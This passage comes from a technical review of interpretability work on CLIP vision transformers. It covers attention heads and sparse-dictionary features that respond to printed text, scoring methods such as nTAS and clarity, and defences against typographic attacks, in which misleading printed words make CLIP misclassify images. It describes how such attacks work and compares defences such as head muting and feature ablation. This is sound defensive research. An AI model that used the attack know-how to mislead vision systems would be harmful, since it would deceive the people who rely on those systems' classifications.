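The clearest feature in the table, an object feature, also matches earlier work. It comes from head 6 in layer 22 of ViT-L/14, which Gandelsman and colleagues had already labelled "Animals". The top five TextSpan sentences for that head include "Curious wildlife" and "An image with dogs".

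One score is based on image similarity and the other on gradients, but they rank heads in much the same way late in the network. In the last fifth of all five models, heads with high nTAS tended to have low clarity, and this relationship was stronger than in earlier layers. Liu and colleagues found a negative correlation in all 29 late layers. If the layers were independent and either direction were equally likely, this would happen about twice in a billion times, but layers of one model aren't independent. With at most 16 heads per layer, no single layer gives a reliable correlation. The correlation is near zero in the first layers of ViT-B/16 and in layers 4 to 10 of ViT-L/14. This matches the results of Hufe and colleagues, whose probes could not recover the written word from the class token until the second half of the network.

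A text head doesn't respond equally to all text. Liu and colleagues traced two attacked images through ViT-B/16, a boar with a neon sign reading "cauliflower" and a melon with a note reading "pot". Head 7 in layer 10 detected "cauliflower" but not "pot". Head 11 in layer 11 covered "pot" accurately but only part of "cauliflower".

The choice of heads depends little on the random starting point used to train the dictionaries. When the researchers retrained the ViT-B/16 dictionaries from two other random starting points, the rankings of the heads by clarity had rank correlations of at least 0.989, where 1 means two rankings agree completely and about 0 means they are unrelated.

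The method also finds text features in the image networks of three chatbots, Qwen3-VL, Gemma 3 and InternVL3.5. One feature in InternVL3.5 fires on typewriter keys, computer keyboards, lettering on bottles and stamped metal, so it seems to detect script. But two training runs on InternVL3.5 selected different sets of heads in the deepest layer the researchers used, and only a quarter of all the selected heads appeared in both sets.

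### Letter heads in other studies

The top five TextSpan sentences for head 8 in layer 22 of ViT-L/14 all name single letters. The sentence pool made this result more likely, because after a first run Gandelsman and colleagues asked ChatGPT for more sentences about patterns they had noticed, including letters, which brought the pool to 3,498. Single letters also appear in the top five of at least three other heads, among unrelated sentences such as "Urban nostalgia", so reading letters probably involves more than one head.

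Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2024), in *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition*, repeated the labelling using only the first principal component of each head's output. For head 8, the sentences were nearly the same as TextSpan's, and the agreement was almost five standard deviations above the average. So the main variation in this head's output over ImageNet photographs has to do with lettering.

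That is true only of the class token. Basile and colleagues found that, in the same head's output to the patch tokens, the first component matched phrases such as "vast natural landscape" and "An irregular shape", with "italic text" in fifth place. Single letters appeared only in the second component. This head's outputs to the class token and to the patches were the least alike of any head in the last four layers. A dictionary of the patch tokens might therefore find much less reading in this head than a dictionary of the class token does.

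Head 10 in layer 23 of the same model, however, seems to respond both to the number of things in a picture and to written numerals. Its top sentences include "Image with six subjects" and "An image of the number 3", and Gandelsman and colleagues labelled it "Counting". Basile and colleagues found it highly active on two collections of images of digits. If it does respond to both, it groups information by topic, whether CLIP read it or saw it, and a dictionary with one encoder per head can't be relied on to separate the two.

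Researchers have also found reading heads outside CLIP, in models that answer questions about images. *How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?* (2025) replaced the text in its images with single characters and listed the five heads most active for each. The characters "1" and "i" shared four heads, and "9", "g" and "q" shared three, so these heads appear to respond to character shapes. *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (2026) searches for heads that fetch a whole word. It scores each head by the probability that its output alone would assign to the right word just before the model transcribes it.

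### Lettering in general or particular words?

Liu and colleagues ran two tests of whether a text head responds to anything that looks like writing or distinguishes one word from another. The results seem at first to conflict.

One test ranked the heads by nTAS with different content in the strip next to the photograph: real words, scrambled glyphs that look like lettering but can't be read, a patch of texture, a solid rectangle, or nothing. The rankings from real words and scrambled glyphs had a correlation of 0.978 in ViT-B/16 and 0.794 in ViT-H/14. So nTAS ranks the heads similarly whether or not the text is readable.

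They also compared these with a ranking of the late heads by the effect of muting them. They muted each head on its own, so that it passed nothing from the patches to the class token, and measured how much of the lost accuracy on attacked images this restored. The nTAS from real words had a rank correlation with this effect of 0.569 in ViT-B/16 and 0.350 in ViT-H/14. The correlations were slightly higher for scrambled glyphs, at 0.622 and 0.385.

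When the strips had no lettering, the correlation between nTAS and the effect of muting fell to 0.175 or less in ViT-H/14, so the score in that model does depend on something that looks like script. In ViT-B/16, solid and blank strips still gave a correlation of about 0.55, almost as high as real words did. The researchers conclude that the smaller model's text heads overlap with heads that attend to image borders. A high nTAS in ViT-B/16 is therefore weak evidence that a head responds specifically to text.

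The other test looked at individual features. The researchers put 100 different words on 2,500 photographs and, for each feature that fires on text, listed the ten images that activated it most. In layer 11 of ViT-B/16, 69% of these features had the same word on at least five of their ten images. In the last six layers of ViT-H/14, the share ranged from 49% to 78%. If the words had made no difference, five or more of a feature's ten images would share a word about once in 400,000 tries.

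Liu and colleagues also tried to find the text patches in an image using one averaged direction per head. The AUROC was between 0.37 and 0.65, where 0.5 is chance, while individual features reached 0.74 to 0.92. They explain that averaging weakens the signal because the features prefer different words.

As a rough calculation, suppose that a head with 64 outputs represents 100 words by 100 unrelated directions. The cosine similarity between their average and any one of them is then only about 0.1. Two unrelated directions in 64 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.125, positive or negative, by chance, so the average is hardly better at recognising a given word than a random direction.

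The head scores survive scrambling because they hardly depend on directions at all. For a random direction, the typical size of $g_j - b$ is proportional to the distance between the patch's value vector and the head's output. Averaged over many directions, nTAS therefore roughly compares

$$a_j\,\|\mathbf{v}_j - \mathbf{x}_i\|$$

for text patches and for other patches. This quantity is large wherever the head attends to a patch with unusual content, and a patch of unreadable lettering can be as unusual as a patch of a real word. So a head can respond to lettering of every kind while the letters determine which of its features fire.

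A word feature in the strict sense fires on one word and not on others. The top ten images show only which word activates a feature most, so a preference for one word doesn't establish that these are word features. If a head's output is nearly the same whenever the same word appears, even a random direction will have one word at the top of its list, the word whose output lies closest to it. Repeating the count with random directions would show how much of the 69% comes from the head and how much from the dictionary. One example also suggests that spelling matters more than meaning. A text feature in ViT-B/16 or one of the larger models had top images with the words "Tamron" and "Tabor", which are alike only in their letters. It resembles the typographic neurons that Goh and colleagues found in the ResNet, such as the one for "-ing".

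Because these features respond most strongly to single words, they can also look like script detectors on ordinary photographs. Most words appear on few ImageNet images. ImageNet will not have ten photographs with the word "pizza" on them, so the top ten images for a "pizza" feature will include whatever other lettering activates it most strongly.

### An ordinary dictionary of the same size

Liu and colleagues also trained ordinary transcoders, which have a single encoder for all the heads, to find out what the separate encoders contribute. Both kinds had the same number of features, limit of 128 active features, training data and random seed.

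The ordinary dictionary predicted the layer's output better than the dictionary with one encoder per head. In ViT-B/16 it left 6.8% to 9.4% of the variance unexplained, compared with 8.8% to 12.0%. In ViT-H/14 it left 10.7% to 21.4% unexplained, compared with 13.6% to 25.8%. This is expected because the ordinary encoder can do everything the separate encoders can and can also combine heads. Gandelsman and colleagues had suggested that some heads may have a coherent role only in combination, and a dictionary with one encoder per head has no single feature for such a role.

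The ordinary dictionary's features were spread almost evenly over the heads. On average, a feature's dominant head accounted for 10% to 14% of its energy. An equal split would give each head 8% in ViT-B/16 and 6% in ViT-H/14, and a random direction's largest share would be slightly higher than that. It therefore makes little sense to assign such a feature to a single head.

The researchers assigned each feature to its dominant head anyway for the comparison. The table shows the rank correlation between each ranking of the heads and the effect of muting each head individually.

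| How the heads are ranked | ViT-B/16 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|
| nTAS, one encoder per head | 0.569 | 0.350 |
| nTAS, ordinary dictionary | 0.576 | 0.340 |
| Gradient without a dictionary | 0.654 | 0.403 |
| Clarity, one encoder per head | 0.712 | 0.404 |
| Clarity, ordinary dictionary | 0.494 | 0.116 |

For nTAS, the kind of dictionary makes no difference, and using no dictionary works better. This fits the calculation above, in which the directions of the features matter little after averaging over them, and the earlier result that random directions are enough to find heads whose removal helps against attacks. Anyone who only wants to know which heads to mute, and can add text to some images, doesn't need a dictionary.

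Separate encoders do matter for clarity, which fell sharply with the ordinary dictionary. Ranking heads by clarity needs neither labels nor added text, and it was the best single ranking in ViT-B/16 and as good as the gradient in ViT-H/14. But the drop doesn't show that the ordinary dictionary's features mix words with objects. If a feature's dominant head supplies only a tenth of it, the average clarity of the features assigned to a head is a poor measure of that head, even if every feature has a clear meaning. The researchers claim that ordinary features combine a visual part from one head with a written part from another, but they infer this from their assumption about how heads divide the work. The table only compares rankings of heads.

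### Shared words mislead the clarity score

Low clarity is a sign of reading only if the model used to compare images gives dissimilar vectors to images that share a word. CLIP can read, so it gives two unrelated photographs more similar vectors when both contain the word "pizza". A feature that responds mainly to one word may then seem as coherent as a feature that responds to pictures of mallards.

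Liu and colleagues tested this by printing different things on the same 2,500 photographs and ranking the heads by clarity each time. They then recalculated clarity with DINOv2, an image network trained without text, using the same top images for each feature. The table gives the rank correlation between each head's clarity and the effect of muting it.

| Printed on the images | ViT-B/16, CLIP | ViT-B/16, DINOv2 | ViT-H/14, CLIP | ViT-H/14, DINOv2 |
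|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.611 | 0.522 | 0.280 | 0.206 |
| One word | 0.479 | 0.590 | 0.135 | 0.230 |
| Five words | 0.166 | 0.592 | 0.000 | 0.284 |
| 100 words | 0.329 | 0.480 | 0.190 | 0.306 |
| Scrambled glyphs | 0.528 | 0.700 | 0.401 | 0.313 |
| A shape without text | 0.610 | 0.555 | 0.251 | 0.177 |

With five words, the clarity score calculated from CLIP's vectors is no longer informative about the heads of ViT-H/14, because it favors single words. The more a feature's top images shared one word, the higher its clarity in CLIP's space, with rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.90. Unreadable glyphs did not harm the score in this way in ViT-H/14 and did so only a little in ViT-B/16, presumably because CLIP doesn't connect them with any meaning that could bring the images' vectors closer together.

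Five words probably harm the ranking more than one does because they make the top images more alike only for text features. If every photograph has the same word, the top images become more alike for mallard features as much as for text features, which partly preserves the ranking. With five words, each is on about 500 photographs, so a text feature's top images can all have the same word, while a mallard feature's have a mixture.

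DINOv2 corrects the score because it compares what the photographs show and has not learned to connect a printed word with its meaning. Ten unrelated photographs with "pizza" printed on them remain dissimilar to DINOv2, so the feature keeps its low clarity. The top images were informative, and the error came only from comparing them in CLIP's space. On photographs with nothing printed on them, though, CLIP's vectors predicted the effect of muting slightly better than DINOv2's in both models.

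## Does any single feature still respond to both the word and the object?

A feature that fires on the printed word "mallard" might also fire on photographs of mallards, and its most strongly activating images can't rule this out. To check, we need to measure its response to photographs of mallards, the printed word "mallard", and unrelated text.

### Four images for four kinds of feature

For a concept such as "spider", the test needs four pictures, showing a spider, the word "spider", another word, and scrambled glyphs that look like writing but can't be read. These invented activations show how the four kinds of feature would respond.

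| Picture of a spider | The word "spider" | Another word | Scrambled glyphs | Kind of feature | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | script detector | −1 |
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | word feature | −1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | object feature | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | combined feature | 0 |

The index compares the activation $P$ on the picture with the activation $W$ on the thing's written name:

$$\text{index} = \frac{P - W}{P + W}$$

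The index runs from −1 for a feature that fires only on the word to 1 for a feature that fires only on the picture. It can't separate a script detector from a word feature, so the test needs the other two images. It can also mislead if a feature mixes kinds. A feature with activations 3, 5, 4 and 4 has an index of −0.25 and looks like a combined feature that leans towards text. But it fires at 4 on any word, so only 1 of its 5 on "spider" has to do with spiders. Subtracting the response to the other word first gives an index of (3 − 1) / (3 + 1), or 0.5.

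The four images also don't include a picture of a different object, so we can't tell whether a feature with activations 6, 0, 0 and 0 would fire on any photograph. A small word will probably activate a feature less than a large one, so a fair test needs many versions of each image.

With 20 photographs, 20 renderings of the name and 20 scrambled versions for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the test takes only 60,000 images. For each class, the images from the other classes supply the other words and pictures, so no more are needed.

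### Tests on people and on CLIP's neurons

Neuroscientists have used a similar design on single neurons in people. *Two-population model for MTL neurons* (2014) describes how they first show a patient many unrelated images to find one that makes a neuron respond, then test the neuron on variants, such as other pictures of the same person and the written and spoken name. According to *A Concept Learning Approach to Multisensory Object Perception* (2014), a neuron that responded to Halle Berry's written name did not respond to the names of other people, animals or places, so it was not responding to writing in general. But even a neuron that passes this test may not stand for the concept the experimenters had in mind. A neuron known for responding to Jennifer Aniston later responded to Lisa Kudrow, who acted in the same television series.

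No published study appears to have run the full test on CLIP's sparse dictionary features. Goh and colleagues came close to running it on CLIP's neurons, since they had both photographs and thousands of rendered words for the spider neuron and others like it.

Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell (2025) came closest to testing this systematically in *Color in Visual-Language Models*, using colours instead of objects. They made 495,000 images in the style of the Stroop test, each showing one of 11 colour names in a font of a different colour on a background of a third colour. In any image that contains red, then, red is either the written word, the font colour or the background colour, and never more than one of these.

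For each neuron in a CLIP ResNet, they took the $N$ image crops that activated it most and calculated the share of the total activation that came from crops with a given colour label $c$:

$$f_c = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{N_c} w_j}{\sum_{l=1}^{N} w_l}$$

Here $w_j$ is the neuron's activation on crop $j$, and $N_c$ is the number of crops with the label. They used this share to sort the neurons into types that nearly match the four kinds of feature:

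| Type | What activates the neuron | Corresponding kind of feature |
|---|---|---|
| Any Word | any writing, in the Stroop images and in ImageNet photographs | script detector |
| Color Word | one colour name, in any font colour | word feature |
| Color | one colour, in the font or the background | object feature |
| Color Multimodal | one colour as a word, as a font colour and as a background | combined feature |

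A fifth type covers neurons whose highest activation on the Stroop images was less than half of their highest on ImageNet.

Arias and colleagues found all four types of neuron. Color Word neurons became more common in deeper layers. Color Multimodal neurons were rarer than neurons selective for text and appeared in shallower layers. Their location surprised the researchers because earlier studies had found multimodal neurons only in deep layers. The researchers suggest Color Multimodal neurons appear in shallower layers because colour is a simpler property than the concepts in those studies.

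The combined neurons stand out less from chance than the word neurons do. Each image has red in only one role, so a neuron that responds equally to all three roles can get at most a third of its activation from each, while a neuron for the word "red" can get all of it from one. By chance, each role would get about 9%. A neuron in a shallow convolutional layer also covers only a small part of the image, perhaps a letter or two, so it might be responding to a shape that happens to occur in the colour's name. The test images included no scrambled glyphs, so the "Any Word" neurons might also fire on things that aren't words.

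### What the Stroop errors say about features

Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used scrambled words in *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, but they studied CLIP's answers and whole image vectors, not single features. When a word named a different color from its ink, CLIP picked the right word 97.8% of the time from captions such as "The text says blue", but the right ink color only about 20% of the time from captions such as "The text is written in red". When they scrambled the letters and kept the font, size, position and ink the same, about 78% of CLIP's answers matched the ink.

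Scrambled letters mostly interfere less than real words do, but the two should interfere equally if script detectors were the cause. The interference must therefore come from something specific to the word, which could be word features or combined features.

It is hard to say whether CLIP has combined or separate features for written and visible colours. Suppose it had only combined features, so that the same one responded to the word "blue" and to blue ink. The word "blue" in red ink would then activate the features for blue and red, and so would the word "red" in blue ink. If both activations were equally strong, CLIP couldn't tell the two images apart, but it reads the word almost perfectly, so it can. If each feature instead fired more strongly for the word, say at 5 compared with 2 for ink, the strongest colour feature would always be the one for the word. CLIP would then name the word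 whether the captions described the word or the ink, which is roughly what happened. Separate features could produce the same errors if the text network failed to distinguish the two sets of captions.

Teker and colleagues also compared image vectors within three sets: ten colour patches, ten grey words and ten coloured words. Adding words to the colour patches spread the vectors apart much more than adding colour to the grey words did, and editing a vector along word directions changed CLIP's preference more reliably than editing it along colour directions. The word therefore affects the vector more than the ink colour does. Comparing vectors across the sets would bear on combined features, by showing whether the grey word "red" lies closer to a red patch than to a blue one.

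Materzyńska and colleagues in effect compared photographs of objects with pictures of the objects' written names, and the two matched about a hundred times as often as chance. So something in CLIP's image vector responds to both the word and the object. It could be a few strong combined features, or many separate features whose directions overlap slightly.

### A CLIP with sparse features of its own

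The most suggestive examples of combined features come from a model that has no separate dictionary. In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) trained a ViT-L/14 on 2.2 billion image-text pairs. They expanded the final vector of both the image and text networks to 55,296 numbers and replaced the negative ones with zero. In the version they studied most closely, only 0.47% of the numbers are above zero on average, so each number behaves much like a dictionary feature.

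The images listed as most strongly activating the "dog" and "cat" features include realistic photographs, abstract logos and pictures of text. A combined feature would produce this mix, but the list doesn't show how the "dog" feature responds to other words, and some of the pictures of text might also contain a dog.

The training makes combined features likely. If $z_j(I)$ and $z_j(t)$ are the activations of feature $j$ for an image and a caption, the similarity between the two is

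$$\text{sim}(I,t) = \frac{\sum_j z_j(I)\, z_j(t)}{\|z(I)\|\;\|z(t)\|}$$

Feature activations are never negative, so an image and a caption can only be similar if they share active features. A photograph of a dog and a poster with the word "dog" can both have captions about dogs, and the simplest way to match both images to their captions is to use a single dog feature for all of them. The text network could instead activate separate features for pictured dogs and the written word, but that uses more features.

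Training a dictionary afterward creates no such pressure, because the dictionary only has to reconstruct activations. Qin and colleagues say their findings about sparse models don't carry over directly to ordinary CLIP models.

### Why purity scores give conflicting answers

The clarity score is one of several monosemanticity scores, which rate a feature by the similarity of the images that activate it most strongly. Whether a photograph of a spider counts as similar to an image of the word "spider" depends on the model used to compare them.

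The combined feature whose 20 strongest images were half spiders and half pictures of the word had a clarity of 0.54, assuming a similarity of 0.3 between a photograph and a word. The clarity rises to 0.69 if the model used to compare the images recognizes written words and gives a similarity of 0.6, and falls to 0.38 if it doesn't and gives a similarity of 0. By Dreyer and colleagues' thresholds, 0.69 is high clarity and 0.38 is low.

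Qin and colleagues compared images with OpenAI's original CLIP, which can recognize written words in images. *The Multi-Faceted Monosemanticity in Multimodal Representations* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) instead used a vision transformer trained on labelled ImageNet pictures, without captions. A feature that fires on both spiders and the word "spider" would probably look purer in the first study than in the second.

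A feature with low visual similarity among its top images may still represent a single concept. *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* (2024) describes earlier work that found CLIP features for death and for music whose top images did not look alike. A high similarity score doesn't prove that a feature represents an object, because almost any model will rate ten pictures of the same word in black type on white as similar.

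*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* argues that the problem is partly one of definition. It lists several criteria that researchers use to call a unit monosemantic, and points out that a unit can pass one and fail another. A combined spider feature shows this well:

| Criterion | Combined spider feature |
|---|---|
| It fires on a coherent set of inputs | depends on whether a spider and its name belong together |
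| It reliably detects a concept | yes, if the concept is "spider in any form" |
| A short description covers its behaviour | yes: "spiders" |
| It has one causal role | probably, if all it does is raise the score for "spider" |
| It can't be split into smaller parts | no, if the picture and the word affect the layer differently |

### Modality scores answer another question

A modality score sounds as if it would settle the matter, because it sorts features into visual and textual ones. Yan and colleagues trained one dictionary on the vectors from both of CLIP's networks and gave it $m$ images with their captions. For each feature $k$ they calculated

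$$R(k) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{(Z_I)_{ik}}{(Z_I)_{ik} + (Z_T)_{ik}}$$

where $(Z_I)_{ik}$ is the feature's activation on image $i$ and $(Z_T)_{ik}$ is its activation on the caption. The score is near 1 for a feature that fires mostly in the image network and near 0 for one that fires mostly in the text network.

Here "text" means the caption given to the text network. A word printed on a label is part of the picture, so it goes into the image network. These invented activations show the consequence, with $R$ calculated from photographs of spiders and the caption "a spider".

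| Feature | Photograph of a spider | Picture of the word "spider" | Caption "a spider" | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| object feature | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0.5 |
| combined feature | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| word feature | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| feature of captions only | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The score is the same for the object feature and the combined feature, because the calculation doesn't use pictures of words. It is also the same for a word feature and a feature that never responds to any image. The text-dominant features that Yan and colleagues describe have nothing to do with lettering. One fires on captions about happy couples, and another on captions with strongly emotional words such as "terrifying".

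Yan and colleagues call a feature cross-modal if its score is within one standard deviation of the average, and they report that most features are cross-modal. In any bell-shaped distribution, about two thirds of the features would fall in that range, wherever the average was, so the size of this group is weak evidence of how many features CLIP's two networks share.

Liu and colleagues' nTAS does test text inside images, but they print words on photographs without matching the word to the picture. A head or feature with a score near 0.5 could therefore draw on both a thing and its name, or on neither in particular.

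### How size and sparsity decide what a feature covers

Even a perfect test would describe the dictionary as well as the model, because the same activations can give a combined feature in one dictionary and two separate features in another. Suppose a photograph of a spider and a picture of the word "spider" each give an activation vector of length one, and the cosine similarity between them is $c$. A dictionary with a feature for each reconstructs both exactly. A dictionary with room for only one does best, if the two images are equally common, with a direction halfway between them, which leaves a squared error on each of

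$$\frac{1-c}{2}$$

If $c$ is 0.2, the error is 0.4, so a second feature would be very useful. If $c$ is 0.9, the error is only 0.05, and a small dictionary will do better using the feature for another concept. A larger dictionary has enough features to use some for small gains, so it is more likely to split the concept.

The split also depends on how common the word is. If the dictionary's training images contain many spiders but rarely the word, the single direction will lie almost exactly on the photograph's. With $c$ at 0.2, the feature then fires at 1 on the photograph and at 0.2 on the word, and its index is 0.67. Top-k would drop the weak activation whenever enough other features fire more strongly. An L1 penalty with $\lambda = 0.4$ would also remove it, because the penalty reduces every activation by $\lambda/2$, here 0.2. In either case the index would rise to 1, and the feature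 would go from slightly combined to purely visual without any change in CLIP.

Sparsity can also merge a word and its object into one feature. On book covers and museum labels, a picture often appears with its name. If the directions for the two are at right angles and each has strength 1, separate features need a total activation of 2, while one feature for the pair needs only 1.41. Such a feature would fire at 0.71 on either part alone, and its index would be 0. If its encoder also subtracts a threshold of 1, it fires at 0.41 on the pair and at 0 on either part, and the four-image test would record 0, 0, 0, 0. A fifth image, a spider with its name beside it, would activate this feature.

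*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) uses a large user study to build a benchmark that aligns its measure of monosemanticity with human perception. It finds that sparsity and dictionary width had the most influence on how monosemantic the features were. This is what we would expect if wide dictionaries split features that respond to both a word and its object. Each resulting feature would respond only to photographs or only to words, so it would seem more monosemantic than the combined feature, even if the model itself represents the two as one thing.

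### Should a dictionary keep the concept whole?

One view is that a good dictionary should have a single spider feature for both the written word and the pictured object. A concept shouldn't depend on how it appears, and researchers value the human neurons for this independence. A single feature is also easier to name and steer. And if CLIP itself uses one direction for both forms, two features would reflect a distinction in the dictionary's training images that is absent from the model.

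The other view is that a dictionary should distinguish a written word from a pictured object. To explain why CLIP labeled an apple an iPod, we need to know whether the image contained an iPod or the word "iPod". Materzyńska and colleagues' projections show that CLIP's vector largely separates the two, so a dictionary that merges them loses information the vector contains.

A compromise would be to have a combined feature for each concept plus a script detector that fires when there is writing. This works if the image contains only one thing. But a photograph of a boar with the word "cauliflower" on it would activate the boar feature, the cauliflower feature and the script detector, and so would a photograph of a cauliflower with the word "boar" on it. Unless the activation strengths differ in some reliable way, nobody could tell from these features which one was written.

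Another compromise is to have one feature for what the picture and the word share and one more for each form. When $c$ is 0.2, the shared feature has strength 0.45 and the form feature 0.89, so each image needs a total activation of 1.34 instead of 1. Each image also uses two of the active features that top-k allows instead of one. Sparsity therefore discourages this arrangement unless other concepts reuse the parts.

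A defence against typographic attacks has to act on the written form and leave the pictured one unchanged, so the second view seems right to me in that respect, and not just as a matter of taste.

### If neurons are already readable

The argument for using dictionaries began with doubts about neurons, which Anthropic (2023) argued aren't a natural unit for human understanding. Cammarata's 2026 essay argues the opposite, with evidence from language models and image classifiers. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (a pole is one sign of a neuron's activation) have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs, while 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

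Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts responding to related things during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The idea first appeared in the 2021 study of CLIP's multimodal neurons. On this account, the spider neuron has a single function, and its response to the written word developed from its response to the animal, or the other way round.

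Shone and Dunlap's evidence supports this reading because they judge a neuron by what it adds to the output, not by what makes it fire. One neuron in a Llama model adds the name "John" for two unrelated inputs, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. By this standard, a CLIP neuron that raises the score for "spider" in response to either a photograph or the written word would also have a single role.

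This makes a multimodal neuron easier to interpret but no better at distinguishing written words from pictured objects. In a transformer, an MLP neuron adds its activation times a fixed vector to the residual stream. If a photograph and a word activate it equally, it adds the same vector for both, and later layers need other information in the residual stream to distinguish them.

The neuron's inputs may show the difference. Tigges and colleagues study which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later ones use its output, and they group its behaviour into modes. In CLIP, this method could show that neurons for legs and webs drive the spider neuron in one mode and neurons for letters drive it in another. They also point out that whether a neuron is polysemantic can depend on what counts as a single concept. The purity scores have the same difficulty with combined features.

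It isn't clear how far the argument extends to CLIP. The audits by Cammarata, Shone and Dunlap, and Tigges and colleagues concern language models, and Cammarata's image classifiers did not learn from captions. In AlexNet, an older image classifier, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that principal components explained the network better than neurons did, because its representations are spread over many neurons.

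A model can also use many neurons at once, even if each one is readable. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open language models need for each token to keep their predictions nearly unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. If CLIP is similar, a typographic attack could act through many readable neurons at once, and a single neuron that responds to both the word "iPod" and pictures of iPods would explain only a small part of the error.

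## Does switching off text features stop typographic attacks, and at what cost?

Whether a feature counts as combined depends partly on the dictionary's size and training images, but a dictionary can be useful without settling that question. Joseph and colleagues took one of their dictionaries for ViT-B/32, set the features that respond to writing to zero, and checked whether CLIP went back to naming the object.

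### Setting 495 features to zero

The dictionary has 49,152 features, 64 for each of the 768 coordinates of the residual stream. To find the ones that respond to text, the team compared ImageNet-100 photographs with copies of them that carried a misleading word. They selected every feature $j$ whose average activation was higher on the attacked copies by more than a threshold $\tau$:

$$F = \big\{\, j \;:\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{attacked}}[f_j(x)] \;>\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{clean}}[f_j(x)] + \tau \,\big\}$$

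They then added any feature whose direction had a cosine similarity above $\lambda$ with a selected one. After trying many values on validation images, they chose $\tau = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, which gave 495 features, about 1% of the dictionary. They set these features to zero in the last layer.

Switching off text features raised accuracy from 66% to 72% on RTA-100, from 63% to 67% on PAINT, and from 54% to 79% on Disentangling, the photographs of Materzyńska and colleagues. It lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs by 0.7 percentage points. CLIP uses only the class token after its last layer, so the edit removes information about the word from that token after the information has already reached it.

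The first selection step probably finds script detectors, while word features can get in only through the similarity step. ImageNet-100 has 100 classes, so if the misleading words were its class names, each word appeared on about one attacked copy in 100. A word feature that fires at 5 on its own word and at 0 otherwise would then raise the average by only 0.05. It would have to fire at 100 to pass the threshold of 1, and Joseph and colleagues treated 150 as the strongest setting worth trying when they steered features.

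That second step may also include object features. A similarity of 0.2 is well above chance, since two unrelated directions in 768 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.04, positive or negative. But 0.2 is still an angle of 78 degrees, and a feature has to be that close to only one of the selected features. A feature for book covers or street signs could easily qualify, because these objects nearly always have lettering.

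The small loss on ImageNet limits how many object features the edit can have removed, but it may still have removed some. ImageNet has 50,000 validation images, so a loss of 0.7 points is 350 images. These could be spread thinly over all 1,000 classes, or they could be all the images CLIP had recognised in about eleven classes, if it had recognised 62% of the images in each. ImageNet has classes for comic books, menus and street signs, and accuracy on those would show whether the edit damaged them, but Joseph and colleagues report only overall accuracy.

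### The other defences

They compared their edit with Defense-Prefix, in which Azuma and Matsui put one trained word vector before every class name. Its training uses pairs of images, a photograph from ImageNet-100 and the same photograph with a wrong class name on it, and the loss has two parts:

$$L = L_{\text{defence}} + 3\,L_{\text{identity}}$$

The first part is large when CLIP, given the class names with the prefix, misclassifies the attacked copy. The second is large when the prefix changes CLIP's probabilities for the clean photograph. Average accuracy on ten ordinary datasets fell from 61.6% to 55.4% without the second part, but only to 60.9% with it.

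The table below includes two other kinds of defence. PAINT fine-tunes the image network on attacked images and then averages the new weights with the old ones. The other kind mutes attention heads, so they pass nothing from the patches to the class token. Dyslexify, the method of Hufe and colleagues, chooses the heads by where they attend and by trial, while Liu and colleagues choose them by clarity or by nTAS, their text attribution score.

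Azuma and Matsui ran the 2023 tests, Joseph and colleagues ran the 2025 tests, and Liu and colleagues ran the 2026 tests. The 2026 figures are averages over five OpenCLIP models. Only rows with the same entry in the first column share a protocol. The last column gives the change in accuracy on ordinary photographs, in percentage points, and all other figures are percentage accuracy. The photographs come from ten datasets in the 2023 tests, ImageNet in the 2025 tests and ImageNet-100 in the 2026 tests.

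| Test | Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT | Disentangling | Ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, ViT-B/32 | none | 47.2 | 50.0 | 43.3 | |
| 2023, ViT-B/32 | Defense-Prefix | 58.0 | 63.6 | 71.9 | −0.6 |
| 2023, ViT-B/32 | forgetting projection | 57.6 | 55.5 | 77.8 | −12.1 |
| 2023, ViT-B/32 | PAINT fine-tuning | 53.6 | 58.2 | 53.2 | −1.9 |
| 2025, ViT-B/32 | none | 66 | 63 | 54 | |
| 2025, ViT-B/32 | Defense-Prefix | 73 | 66 | 83 | not given |
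| 2025, ViT-B/32 | 495 features at zero | 72 | 67 | 79 | −0.7 |
| 2025, ViT-B/32 | features and prefix | 73 | 67 | 88 | not given |
| 2026, five models | none | 55.1 | 55.1 | 45.6 | |
| 2026, five models | Defense-Prefix | 63.6 | 67.8 | 67.8 | −0.1 |
| 2026, five models | Dyslexify | 66.1 | 70.9 | 63.7 | −0.3 |
| 2026, five models | heads muted by clarity | 69.9 | 70.9 | 82.4 | −1.0 |
| 2026, five models | heads muted by nTAS | 70.8 | 71.6 | 75.8 | −0.4 |
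| 2026, five models | clarity, adaptive | 67.7 | 68.4 | 76.8 | −0.2 |
| 2026, five models | nTAS, adaptive | 69.4 | 70.5 | 73.0 | −0.3 |

Rows from different tests aren't directly comparable, because even the undefended scores differ between tests. The 2023 and 2025 tests both used a ViT-B/32 and the same three sets of photographs, yet the undefended model scored 11 to 19 points higher in 2025. Joseph and colleagues don't explain the difference. They may have used different weights for the same architecture or given CLIP a different list of labels to choose from.

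### Testing the claims for the dictionary

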